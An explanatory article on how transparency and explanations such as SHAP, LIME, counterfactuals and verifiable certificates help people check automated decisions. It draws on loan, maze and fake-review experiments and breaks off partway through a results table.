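# When transparency and explanations help people check automated systems

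## Who checks automated systems, and with what

An automated system is software that makes or recommends a decision. It can be as simple as a credit-scoring formula that a clerk could work out on paper, or as complex as a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. Banks use automated systems to price loans, doctors consult them about diagnoses, and judges in some countries see a computer's prediction before they decide on bail. These systems make mistakes, and catching them requires verification, which means finding out whether an output, or a claim about a system, is correct.

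People who want to check a system usually ask for transparency or an explanation. Transparency means making information about a system available to someone outside it. That information may be only that the system exists, or it may include the system's rules, data, code, performance or internal workings. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Neither guarantees that the system works well. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency, notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but that outsiders have trouble establishing whether an opaque system is accurate or fair.

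There is no agreed distinction between "explainability" and "interpretability". Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led there. NIST reverses these definitions. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, treat the terms as more or less interchangeable. A rule that requires an "explainable" model can therefore mean different things depending on whose definitions the reader uses.

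### One refused loan

Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 a year applies for a loan. The bank's software estimates a 24 percent chance that she will default (fail to repay). The bank lends only to people who score below 15 percent, so a loan officer sends her a refusal. Several people now have reason to check what happened, and they want to know different things.

A decision-maker receives a system's advice and makes the final decision. A loan officer in this role wants to know whether an applicant's score is right. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer earlier applicants who resemble the current one, and the IBM demonstration in *AI Explainability 360* (2021) also shows those earlier customers' repayment records. But the officer may not really make the decision. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) work through a similar loan and conclude that the employee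 who meets the customer probably just communicates a result, under rules that more senior staff have set. If so, the real decision-makers are the senior staff, who may never see the customer's file.

The applicant is the affected person, the one the decision is about. She wants to know whether the bank has its facts right and whether its reasons are good. She can spot errors that nobody inside the bank could, such as a missed payment on her record that belongs to someone with the same name. She may also want to know what would get her the loan next time.

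Developers worry that the model has learned something false. A model is the calculation that turns inputs into an output. In machine learning, a computer derives that calculation from past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so the model can pick up a pattern that holds only in those examples. One image-recognition system identified horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse photographs. A lending model could go wrong in the same way, and its accuracy on old records would still look fine.

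An auditor is someone outside the team that built the system who examines it for a regulator, a court, a client or the public. In lending, the auditor mainly checks whether the system treats groups of people lawfully. The auditor can't determine this from a single file and needs a large number of decisions, along with information about who the applicants were.

The public also has an interest in whether banks should use such a system at all, but nobody in particular has the job of judging this. Tomsett and colleagues list six roles around a machine learning system, including one for people whose records were used to train it, but none for the general public. NIST leaves the decision on whether AI is the right tool to the organisations that build and use it, informed by a broad set of interested parties. The 2018 paper *Transparent to whom* argues that there is no accountability for algorithms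 without a critical audience.

Other lists divide the roles differently. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) includes business owners, who want to know what a system can do and whether it complies with regulation. People also move between these roles. In interviews summarised in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), people took up the viewpoints of roles other than their own at different times. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment tool while learning to use it, and an explanation of a patient's score when treating that patient.

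The parties also don't all want the same things disclosed. A lender may fear that disclosure will lead to gaming, in which people change what a system measures without changing what the lender wants it to measure. For example, an applicant who keeps a friend's money in her account for a week looks richer but is no more likely to repay.

### Checking an output and checking a system

The loan officer and the applicant check a single output. The auditor and the public check the system as a whole, and the developer alternates between the two. Researchers call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of the model's overall behaviour global.

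In a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Jung and Bracke (2019) describe training a machine learning model on data from 6 million UK mortgages to predict default. They tested the model, without looking inside it, to find which factors drove its prediction for each borrower. For one borrower, the answer might be the high price of the house, but when they averaged thousands of these explanations, the age of the mortgage mattered most. The main drivers overall were very similar to those in a simpler model, with a few exceptions such as the interest rate.

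None of this showed how the machine learning model would behave in new conditions. In the simple model, the link between interest rate and default risk is a straight line, so anyone can extend it to a rate of 10 percent, which the data never contained. The machine learning model has no such line, and Jung and Bracke conclude that only explicit testing can show what it would predict at that rate.

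The refused loan has the same gap. If applicants like this one have a 24 percent chance of default, about three in four would repay, so a single repayment could not prove the score wrong. The bank will not see whether she would have repaid, because it never made the loan. A checker can use her file to verify the facts that went in and whether the calculation ran as designed. To find out whether 24 percent is right for people like her, the checker has to test the system against the outcomes of many borrowers.

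A confidence score is a system's own estimate of the probability that its output is right. For example, software that labels an application "will repay, 90 percent" estimates a 90 percent chance that the label is correct. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90 of every 100 applicants with that label do repay. A well-calibrated system can still be wrong about an individual, such as an applicant whose record includes someone else's missed payment.

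### Faithful explanations and useful ones

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Examples include a short decision tree (a chain of if-then questions) and a scorecard that adds up points. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) presents a more elaborate interpretable model, which groups an applicant's details into meaningful subscales, scores each one and combines the scores. An online display lets the user trace how the model produced its result.

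Other models are complex and need a second method to explain an output after they have produced it. This is called a post-hoc explanation. Many post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. If the average applicant scores 10 percent and this one scores 24, an attribution might assign 9 points to the missed payment, 6 to her income and minus 1 to her long stay at one address. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe two common ways to estimate these contributions. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the prediction among the inputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) changes the applicant's details slightly, re-runs the model and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation instead gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. In one of their examples, an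 applicant earning £30,000 would have received the loan if they had earned £45,000.

The second method is separate from the model, so its account can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model really computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A text generator trained on explanations written by humans will produce plausible ones, but they may not match the model's computation. In the paper's worst case, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can directly observe a language model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*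 (2026) notes that researchers use proxies instead, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful. An explanation is useful to a checker if it helps them find and act on errors, sometimes by making an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. A printout of every parameter in a neural network (a model made of many layers of simple calculations) would be perfectly faithful but would not help the loan officer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

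An unfaithful explanation can occasionally still be useful, depending on what someone is checking. If the bank's list of reasons gets the weights wrong but mentions the missed payment, the applicant can still discover that the payment was not hers. A developer using the same list to find a fault would look in the wrong part of the model.

### The tools

Each tool gives certain information to certain people. The last column lists the question about the loan that the information could answer, if it is accurate and the recipient can understand it.

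| Tool | What the checker receives | Who usually receives it | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each input's share in the score | Loan officer, developer | Which facts drove this score? |
| Interpretable model | The whole calculation | Loan officer, developer, auditor | Does each step make sense? |
| Similar past cases | Records of comparable applicants | Loan officer | Did people like her repay? |
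| Confidence score | The estimated probability that the output is right | Loan officer | Does this file need a closer look? |
| Written reasoning and cited sources | A language model's account of its steps, with references | Anyone who reads the output | Do the steps and sources support the conclusion? |
| Inspection of internals | The model's parameters and intermediate values | Developer, specialist auditor | Has the model learned something false? |
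| Reasons for the decision | The main grounds for refusal, sometimes with a counterfactual | Applicant | Are the facts right, and what can she contest or change? |
| Public register | The system's existence, purpose and owner | Public, journalists | Should the bank use it at all? |
| Audit | Decision records, code or the chance to run test cases | Auditor | Does the system treat groups lawfully? |

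The audience for explanations grows over a system's life. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), researchers, data scientists and domain experts use explanations during development to debug and refine the model. After deployment, managers and engineers need them too, partly to justify outputs to clients and customers. A loan officer can easily end up with an attribution chart that a developer chose for debugging, not for answering the loan officer's question.

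### From credit scoring to machine learning

People wanted reasons for automated decisions before most of the tools for explaining them existed. As automated credit scoring spread in the 1970s, the U.S. Congress's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) entitled refused applicants to a statement of reasons. In the same decade, MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Trained neural networks had no such rules to list, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from them.

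The phrase "algorithmic transparency" is often credited to a 2016 paper by Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska, who asked 50 people from the news media and universities what newsrooms could disclose about their algorithms. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, had begun a campaign under that name in 2015, as EPIC (2017) told Congress. Methods for explaining machine learning multiplied in the same period. LIME appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, and in 2019 Arya and colleagues released a toolkit of eight methods. Official interest in transparency also grew. Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023) cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics in which transparency was the most common principle.

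### What counts as a better check

A popular principle can still fail in practice, and asking people whether they like an explanation, or whether it makes them trust the system more, will not reveal the failure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with the advice. Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and the opposite error is rejecting correct advice. An explanation that makes people suspicious of everything will stop them from accepting wrong advice but will also make them reject correct advice.

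Accuracy alone can also mislead. Suppose researchers give a loan officer 100 old applications whose outcomes they already know. Alone, he judges 70 correctly, and the software gets 80. If he accepts all of the software's advice, his score rises to 80 even though he has checked nothing. A joint score of 85 would be complementary performance, meaning that the person and the system do better together than either does alone. To beat the software's score, he has to overrule it in more cases where it is wrong than where it is right.

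Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and results from novices may not carry over to an experienced loan officer or a radiologist. An evaluation of a tool should therefore specify the checker, the type of error and the domain. It should test whether the information helps that person find more of these errors than she would without it, and whether she can act on what she finds.

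## How an explanation can make an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider this more important than whether the explanation is faithful to how the system reached its answer, because an argument someone constructs after reaching an answer by intuition can still help others check it. They limit their claim to cases where a system makes a recommendation and a person decides, and they accept that explanations may help developers and auditors in other ways.

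### Finding an answer and checking it

The main example is a maze. The software outputs "yes" if some route leads from the entrance to the exit, and "no" otherwise. A person who receives only a "yes" can't check it without solving the maze herself, so she has to accept it on trust or ignore it. If the software also draws the route, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

In problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, an answer can be hard to find but quick to check. Fok and Weld's example, put in terms of a map, is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour every country so that no two neighbours match. A map of 60 countries has 3 to the power of 60 possible colourings, which is about 4 followed by 28 zeros, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every large map. But anyone can check a finished colouring by looking once at each border, and a map of 60 countries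 has fewer than 200 borders. The finished colouring is a certificate, meaning evidence that makes a "yes" quick to confirm. A mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line is also a certificate. Fok and Weld think a useful explanation is a certificate that a person can check.

A certificate may support only one possible answer. A valid route proves that the maze has a solution, but a route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution, because another route may work. If the software answers "no", it has no route to draw. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. Such a certificate still saves effort, because the person can accept every answer that comes with a valid route and spend her time on the rest.

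The same explanation can stop helping if the question changes slightly. Suppose the maze has three exits and the software has to name the nearest. Seeing a route to one exit does little to help a person check the answer, because she would have to measure the other two routes herself. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would. They also predict that drawing 90 percent of a route through an ordinary maze would still help, because the person would have little left to work out.

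Fok and Weld did not test these predictions, but *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments with partial explanations. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The software suggested a solution with no explanation, a full one or a partial one, and the partial explanations reduced overreliance. This agrees with the prediction that an incomplete explanation can help, but the experimenters left something out to make people think, whereas Fok and Weld expect a partial route to help because it saves most of the work.

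Whether an explanation can act as a certificate also depends on the task. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and a system answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia article that says so. If the reader trusts the encyclopedia, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. Now suppose the system is asked whether a film review is positive. It answers "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer concludes that the film is disappointing. The highlighted words may be what caused the model's output, but the reader still has to read the whole review to find out that the output is wrong.

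Explanations like this can occasionally expose an obvious mistake. If software diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has a good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld argue that this rarely improves decisions, because wrong answers often come with believable explanations, as in the film review, and right answers sometimes come with bad ones. A person who rejects a right answer because of its bad explanation makes a new mistake. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the problem from scratch, so she saves no time.

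Some answers have no certificate. For example, whether a loan applicant will repay depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether she loses her job.

### What perfect checking is worth

Even a very inaccurate system can be useful if people can always tell whether its answers are correct. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories and gets 80 percent right on her own. The software gets only 10 percent right, but its explanations always let her tell whether its answer is correct. Out of 100 images, she accepts the software's 10 right answers and sorts the other 90 herself, getting 72 of them right. Together they get 82 percent right, more than either would alone. In general, if the system's accuracy is p and the person's is q, the team's accuracy is p + (1 − p)q. A less skilled person who gets 50 percent right alone would reach 55 percent with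 the same software.

Both people rely on the software perfectly, accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, but their scores are 27 points apart. This is one reason Fok and Weld would rather measure how well the person and system perform together than how appropriately the person relies on the system.

The example assumes the person is as accurate on the 90 images the software gets wrong as she is on images in general. If the software is right only about easy images she would have sorted correctly anyway, the team stays at 80 percent. The example also leaves out the effort of checking 100 explanations to get two more images right.

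### The results of 29 comparisons

Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments on explanations. In 21 of them, the person and the system together did no better than the better of the two alone. In three others they did, but people also achieved this with only the recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing. In the remaining five, the person and the system together clearly did better than either alone. The tasks in those five were quiz questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. Fok and Weld judged these to be the only results where the explanation made it possible to verify the system's answer.

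The theory matches the results perfectly, but Fok and Weld, who proposed it, also decided which explanations allowed verification. Some of those decisions were close. For example, two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld classed the written explanations in one as not verifiable and the interactive explanations in the other as verifiable, and only the interactive ones succeeded. Knowing the results may have influenced these classifications. The 21 failures are also less varied than their number suggests, since at least 17 involved feature attributions. An experiment that kept the task the same and changed only how hard the answer is to check would give better evidence.

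### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments of this kind with 731 paid online participants (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). They suspected that earlier explanations had failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, guessing the calories in a photographed meal might require estimating and adding up the ingredients, and checking the software's list of ingredients takes nearly as long.

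Each participant saw mazes with four exits and had to find the one that led out. Simulated software named the right exit in 80 percent of the mazes. In pilot studies, people working alone had chosen correctly in 83.5 percent of mazes, so participants had no strong reason to defer to the software or to ignore it. They practised first, with feedback after each maze. During the test they received no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the software was. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of the software's wrong answers that people accepted. Random guessing would produce a rate of 25 percent.

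In some conditions the software gave only its answer, and in others it also showed a path to the exit. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. The small mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the large ones 50 by 50.

Most of the differences in the table are on the scale of a statistical model, not in percentage points. Each has a 95 percent credible interval, the range that has a 95 percent probability of containing the true difference under the model. If the range includes zero, the experiment did not establish a difference.

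| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw a highlighted path | The path made no clear difference in small mazes (0.2, from −1.7 to 2.2) or medium ones (0.9, from −0.3 to 2.1). It reduced overreliance in large mazes (1.7, from 0.9 to 2.8). |
| 2 | 340, including 170 from study 1 | Whether the path was highlighted or written out in words | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted path in medium mazes (1.6, from 0.6 to 2.8) and large ones (1.6, from 0.7 to 2.6). |
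| 3 | 286, including 255 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the path made an error, in large mazes | Overreliance averaged 0 percent when the path turned blue after crossing a wall. |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for each right answer, in large mazes | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus (0.9, from 0.4 to 1.5) and with a highlighted path (2.5, from 1.7 to 3.4). |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size and type of path | This study measured how much people would pay for the path, not overreliance. |

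People could easily find the exit of a small maze on their own, so highlighting the path saved them little work. Without the highlighted path, they accepted many more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. The path made a clear difference only in large mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone.

The written path was a list of steps such as "left, up, right". It contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to match each word to the maze. An exploratory analysis found no difference between giving people the written path and giving them no explanation, for any size of maze. An explanation can therefore contain everything a checker needs and still not help if using it takes too much effort.

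Study 3 tested whether overreliance would disappear if errors were obvious enough. When the path changed colour where it broke through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version. A path that simply stopped at the wall was no better than the ordinary highlighted path.

In the fifth study, people chose between solving a maze with only the software's answer for 100 credits and solving it with the answer and a path for fewer credits. The experimenters adjusted the lower payment until a person found the two options about equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. People thus placed the most value on the explanations that reduced overreliance in the other studies.

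These experiments support the idea that people check more when checking takes little effort. But the explanations were unusually good, because they contained a visible mistake whenever the answer was wrong and never when it was right. Real software may show a valid-looking explanation for a wrong answer, or a faulty one for a right answer. The stakes were also low, and some participants enjoyed solving mazes.

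In an earlier version of this research, Vasconcelos and colleagues planned two studies in which people answered questions from Wikipedia text and the software highlighted the answer. The effects appeared small, so they stopped early. They think the harder condition, which had five paragraphs instead of one, was still too easy because people could skim for key words. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and Fok and Weld use questions like these as their example of when a highlighted passage can verify an answer.

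Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found the opposite pattern to the mazes. Their feature-based explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The difference probably comes from the type of explanation. A person can check a path through a maze by following it, even without knowing the way out beforehand. A list of influential features mainly helps someone who already has some idea of the answer, which people may not have in a hard case.

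### When checking is worth the effort

A short calculation shows how these costs interact. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is simpler than any real decision. Let B be the value of a right answer, and suppose that a wrong answer is worth nothing. The system is right with probability p and the person with probability q. Solving the problem costs her s in effort and checking the system's answer costs her v, in the same units as B. A check always shows whether the answer is right. Her average result is then:

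- pB if she accepts the answer without checking
- qB − s if she ignores the system and solves the problem herself
- pB + (1 − p)(qB − s) − v if she checks every answer and solves the problem herself only when the answer is wrong.

Checking therefore beats accepting when v < (1 − p)(qB − s). The right-hand side is the chance that the system is wrong, multiplied by what she gains by solving the problem in that case.

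Suppose B is 10, p is 0.8, q is 0.9 and s is 3. Accepting brings 8 on average and solving alone brings 6. Checking beats accepting only if the effort it takes is below 0.2 × (9 − 3), or 1.2. If tracing a highlighted path takes 0.5, checking brings 8.7 and is the best choice. If checking a written path takes 2, it brings only 7.2, and she does better by accepting every answer. Without a path, she can check only by solving the maze, which is also worse than accepting.

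This is what happened in the large mazes. In a small maze, solving might take only 0.5 in effort, so solving alone brings 8.5. That is more than accepting brings, so she will catch most errors even without an explanation. If the pay, B, rises to 20 in the large maze, the limit rises to 3, and even the written path is worth checking.

Checking becomes less worthwhile as the system improves. If the system is right 95 percent of the time instead of 80, the limit on worthwhile effort per check falls from 1.2 to 0.3, and at 99 percent it is 0.06. Suppose a person checks 100 answers and each check takes 0.5 units of effort, for a total of 50. At 80 percent accuracy, she catches 20 errors, and correcting them brings a gain of 120, an average of 6 each. At 99 percent, the same effort catches one error worth 6. A more accurate system therefore needs explanations that take much less effort to check,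 or people will have good reason to stop checking and will miss the errors that remain.

Checking is more worthwhile when wrong answers do damage. Suppose a wrong answer has a value of −20 instead of 0. Catching an error then gains 24 on average, even allowing for the chance that the person gets it wrong too. At 99 percent accuracy, the most effort worth spending on a check rises from 0.06 to 0.24, which is still less than the 0.5 needed to trace a highlighted path. The person who checks may also not be the one who suffers the damage. If a hospital bears the loss from a mistake, a busy doctor may check less than the hospital would want.

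The image sorter, by contrast, would never accept unchecked answers from a system that is right only 10 percent of the time, so her alternative to checking is to ignore it. If a right answer is worth 10 to her and the effort of sorting an image counts as 3 against that, she gets 5 per image on average on her own. Checking the software's answer first brings 5.5 minus the effort of checking, so the software is useful to her only if that effort is less than 0.5.

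### The value of an explanation for a perfect reasoner

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves decisions. Their method compares real people with an ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how likely each outcome is given the available information and always chooses the action with the best expected result.

In one of their examples, a doctor has to decide whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one scores 0.5 either way, so a biopsy is the better choice when the probability of disease is above 50 percent.

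Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else should never order a biopsy, which gives her an average score of 0.5. Then suppose an X-ray divides the patients into two equal groups, with disease rates of 70 percent and 10 percent. An ideal reasoner orders biopsies only for the first group and gets an average score of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60.

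A real doctor reads the X-rays less well than the ideal reasoner. She also orders biopsies for half of the patients, but 60 percent of the patients she biopsies have the disease, as do 20 percent of those she doesn't. She scores 0.55. If an explanation helps her raise her score to 0.57, it has closed part of the gap between her and the ideal reasoner.

Guo and colleagues define three values that describe these gaps. In the formulas, R is the average score of an ideal reasoner who has the information in brackets, X is the inputs, such as the X-ray, and H is the decisions people make without the explanation.

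| Value | Formula | What it measures | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | R(X) − R(nothing) | The most that anyone could gain from using the inputs well | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(H) | How much of that gain people's own decisions leave unused | 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 |
| Behavioural | People's average score with the explanation − their score without it | What the explanation achieves in an experiment | 0.57 − 0.55 = 0.02 |

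Researchers can estimate the first two values before testing an explanation on people. If the theoretical value is small, even a perfect explanation could not improve decisions much. If the human-complementary value is small, people already use most of the useful information in the inputs.

The first two formulas don't include the explanation because an ideal reasoner doesn't need one. The software computes its explanation from the inputs and its own output. An ideal reasoner who has both could work out the explanation herself, so receiving it doesn't change her view of how likely each outcome is, and her decisions get neither better nor worse. If Y is the output and Z the explanation, then R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y). The formal proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell published in the 1950s, which implies that a signal computed from other information, without any further knowledge of the outcome,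 can't support better decisions than that information does.

In the maze experiments, for example, the drawing of the maze already determined the right exit, so a perfect reasoner would have gained nothing from a highlighted path. The path helped participants because they could not see the answer at a glance. Explanations computed in this way can help only people who don't make full use of the information they already have.

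Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation could make an answer easier to check. Some people get only a blurred impression of the inputs, and an explanation may make it easier for them to judge how likely the disease is. Others understand the inputs but don't have time to work out the best action. An explanation can help them judge whether to follow the system's output, for instance if they compare the highlighted features with what they would have expected. But someone who knows nothing about how the inputs and outputs relate to the disease can't judge an explanation, so it would help them only if it included direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the output is right.

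The method was also tested on real hospital records and chest X-rays. The disease was a heart problem identified from blood tests, and not ordering a biopsy again scored 0.5. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a doctor could score without looking at any patient's inputs, so there was room for explanations to help.

They then compared four explanations: SHAP, LIME, the most similar patient with the same predicted label, and the most similar patient with the opposite one. On their own, the similar patients gave an ideal reasoner more information about the disease than SHAP and LIME did, but all four explanations contained much less information than the X-ray and the other inputs. None of them added much to the human decisions either.

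However, Guo and colleagues simulated those human decisions by applying a set of rules to radiology reports. The human-complementary value was about 0.12, so the simulated decisions on their own gave an ideal reasoner almost no advantage. Real doctors may well do better, and we can't tell from this example whether any of the explanations would help them.

### What survives of the verifiability claim

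Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation has to be verifiable to be useful. In their view, verifiability and usefulness coincide only if the explanation directly reveals the true state, such as whether a patient has a disease. An explanation can also help indirectly. It might show a doctor that the system is unreliable, which leads her to use her own knowledge instead.

An explanation can help a person and a system get more answers right together even if the person never verifies an answer, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the system is right 80 percent of the time and the person 70 percent. The system's explanation looks odd for 40 percent of its wrong answers but only 5 percent of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, 12 have odd explanations, and 8 of those are wrong. The person solves these 12 problems herself and gets about 8 right, if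 she is as accurate on them as usual. She accepts the other 88 answers, of which 76 are right. Together they get about 84 percent right, more than either would alone.

Fok and Weld could accept much of this. They describe verification as a matter of degree and mention that a doctor could use the highlighted mark outside the lung as a warning sign. But if a warning sign counts as partial verification, their claim weakens. It then means little more than that an explanation helps if it makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart, which is also consistent with Guo and colleagues' account.

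They also use different measures of success. Fok and Weld ask whether a person working with the system does better than either alone, while behavioural value only compares people with and without the explanation. Fok and Weld's table lists an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews as a failure, but Guo and colleagues re-analysed it and found that explanations made people more accurate. Both can be right if people improved but remained less accurate than the software.

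Verifiability is therefore useful in practice, though not strictly necessary. Someone can check a path through a maze by tracing it, without knowing the software's record. But to rely on odd-looking explanations as a sign of error, she has to know how often they accompany wrong answers, which she can only learn from many past cases with known outcomes. If she is mistaken, and 12 percent of right answers and 12 percent of wrong ones have odd explanations, overruling those answers would reduce the team's score to about 79 percent, which is worse than accepting everything.

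## Feature attributions and simple models as aids to a decision-maker

At least 17 of the 21 failures in Fok and Weld's table involved feature attributions. The arithmetic behind an attribution shows what a decision-maker can learn from it.

### Calculating a Shapley value

SHAP's method comes from game theory. In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributes. SHAP treats the features as the team and the model's output as the winnings.

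Suppose a model uses two features to estimate the chance that a hotel review is fake. Feature A is that the review says nothing about the hotel's layout, and feature B is that it contains few concrete words. The model outputs 0.2 for a review with neither feature, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.8 with both. Someone who sees an output of 0.8 may want to know how much each feature contributed.

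How much feature A raises the output depends on whether it is added before or after feature B. Adding A to a review with neither feature raises the output by 0.3, but adding it to a review that already has B raises the output by 0.5. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders of adding the features.

| Order | What A adds | What B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
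| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.6, which is exactly the difference between the output of 0.8 and the starting point of 0.2.

For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the example, this share is one half in both terms of the sum.

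The number of sets doubles with each extra feature. A model with 20 features would have to produce more than a million outputs to explain one prediction, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software typically replaces an omitted feature with values from other records, and the attribution depends on which records it uses. For example, a low income may explain much of a refused applicant's score compared with the average applicant, but very little compared with other refused applicants.

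Shapley values also don't show how features combine. In the example, A alone adds 0.3 and B alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.6 instead of 0.4. The Shapley values split the extra 0.2 equally between them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index, which lists the effects of combinations separately. It would give 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for the pair. This is more informative, but the list can be long, because a model with 20 features has 190 pairs.

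### LIME and interpretable models

LIME would remove features from the same review at random and fit a simple sum to the model's outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original review. If each missing feature halves a version's weight, the best-fitting sum starts at 0.11 and adds 0.43 for A and 0.23 for B. For the original review it gives about 0.78, slightly below the model's output of 0.8. If all four versions had equal weight, LIME would give 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, the same as the Shapley values. Two people who run LIME with different settings can therefore get different explanations of the same output.

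An interpretable model does not need such an estimate. The rule in the example is short enough to print in full. It starts at 0.2, adds 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, and adds another 0.2 if both are present. Anyone with this rule can calculate the output for any review and see that the features reinforce each other. The Shapley value of 0.4 for A does not appear in the rule, although it is a correct average of what the rule does.

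All three explanations describe the model, and none shows whether the review is fake. The output of 0.8, the attributions and the rule would all be the same if the reviewer had really stayed at the hotel and simply wrote vaguely. As with the refused loan, only the outcomes of many similar cases can show whether 0.8 is a reasonable estimate.

An attribution can still help a person who has information the model lacks. If she knows the hotel is two rooms above a pub, she may see that a missing description of its layout means little, and discount the 0.4. The experiments below tested whether people do this.

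### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, chose the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half genuine and half made up by paid online workers. Earlier research had found that people do no better than chance on these reviews. Lai and Tan's model adds up a weight for each word, so its attributions come directly from its calculation. After training on 80 percent of the reviews, it classified 87 percent of the remaining 320 correctly.

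Each version of the experiment had 80 online participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every right answer. Some saw only the review. Others also saw the model's answer, highlights on the ten words with the largest weights, or both. Some also read that the model was about 87 percent accurate.

Highlights without the model's answer helped people only slightly. The answer alone raised their accuracy by about 21 percent relative to no help. The answer with a statement of the model's accuracy raised it by about 46 percent, from 51.1 to 74.6 percent correct, according to Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. When people saw the model's answer, highlights worked about as well as the accuracy statement.

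Guo and colleagues re-analysed this experiment and included a version in which the software highlighted random words. They compared each explanation with the model's answer alone. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how precise each estimate is.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Words that mattered to the model | 10 (7 to 13) |
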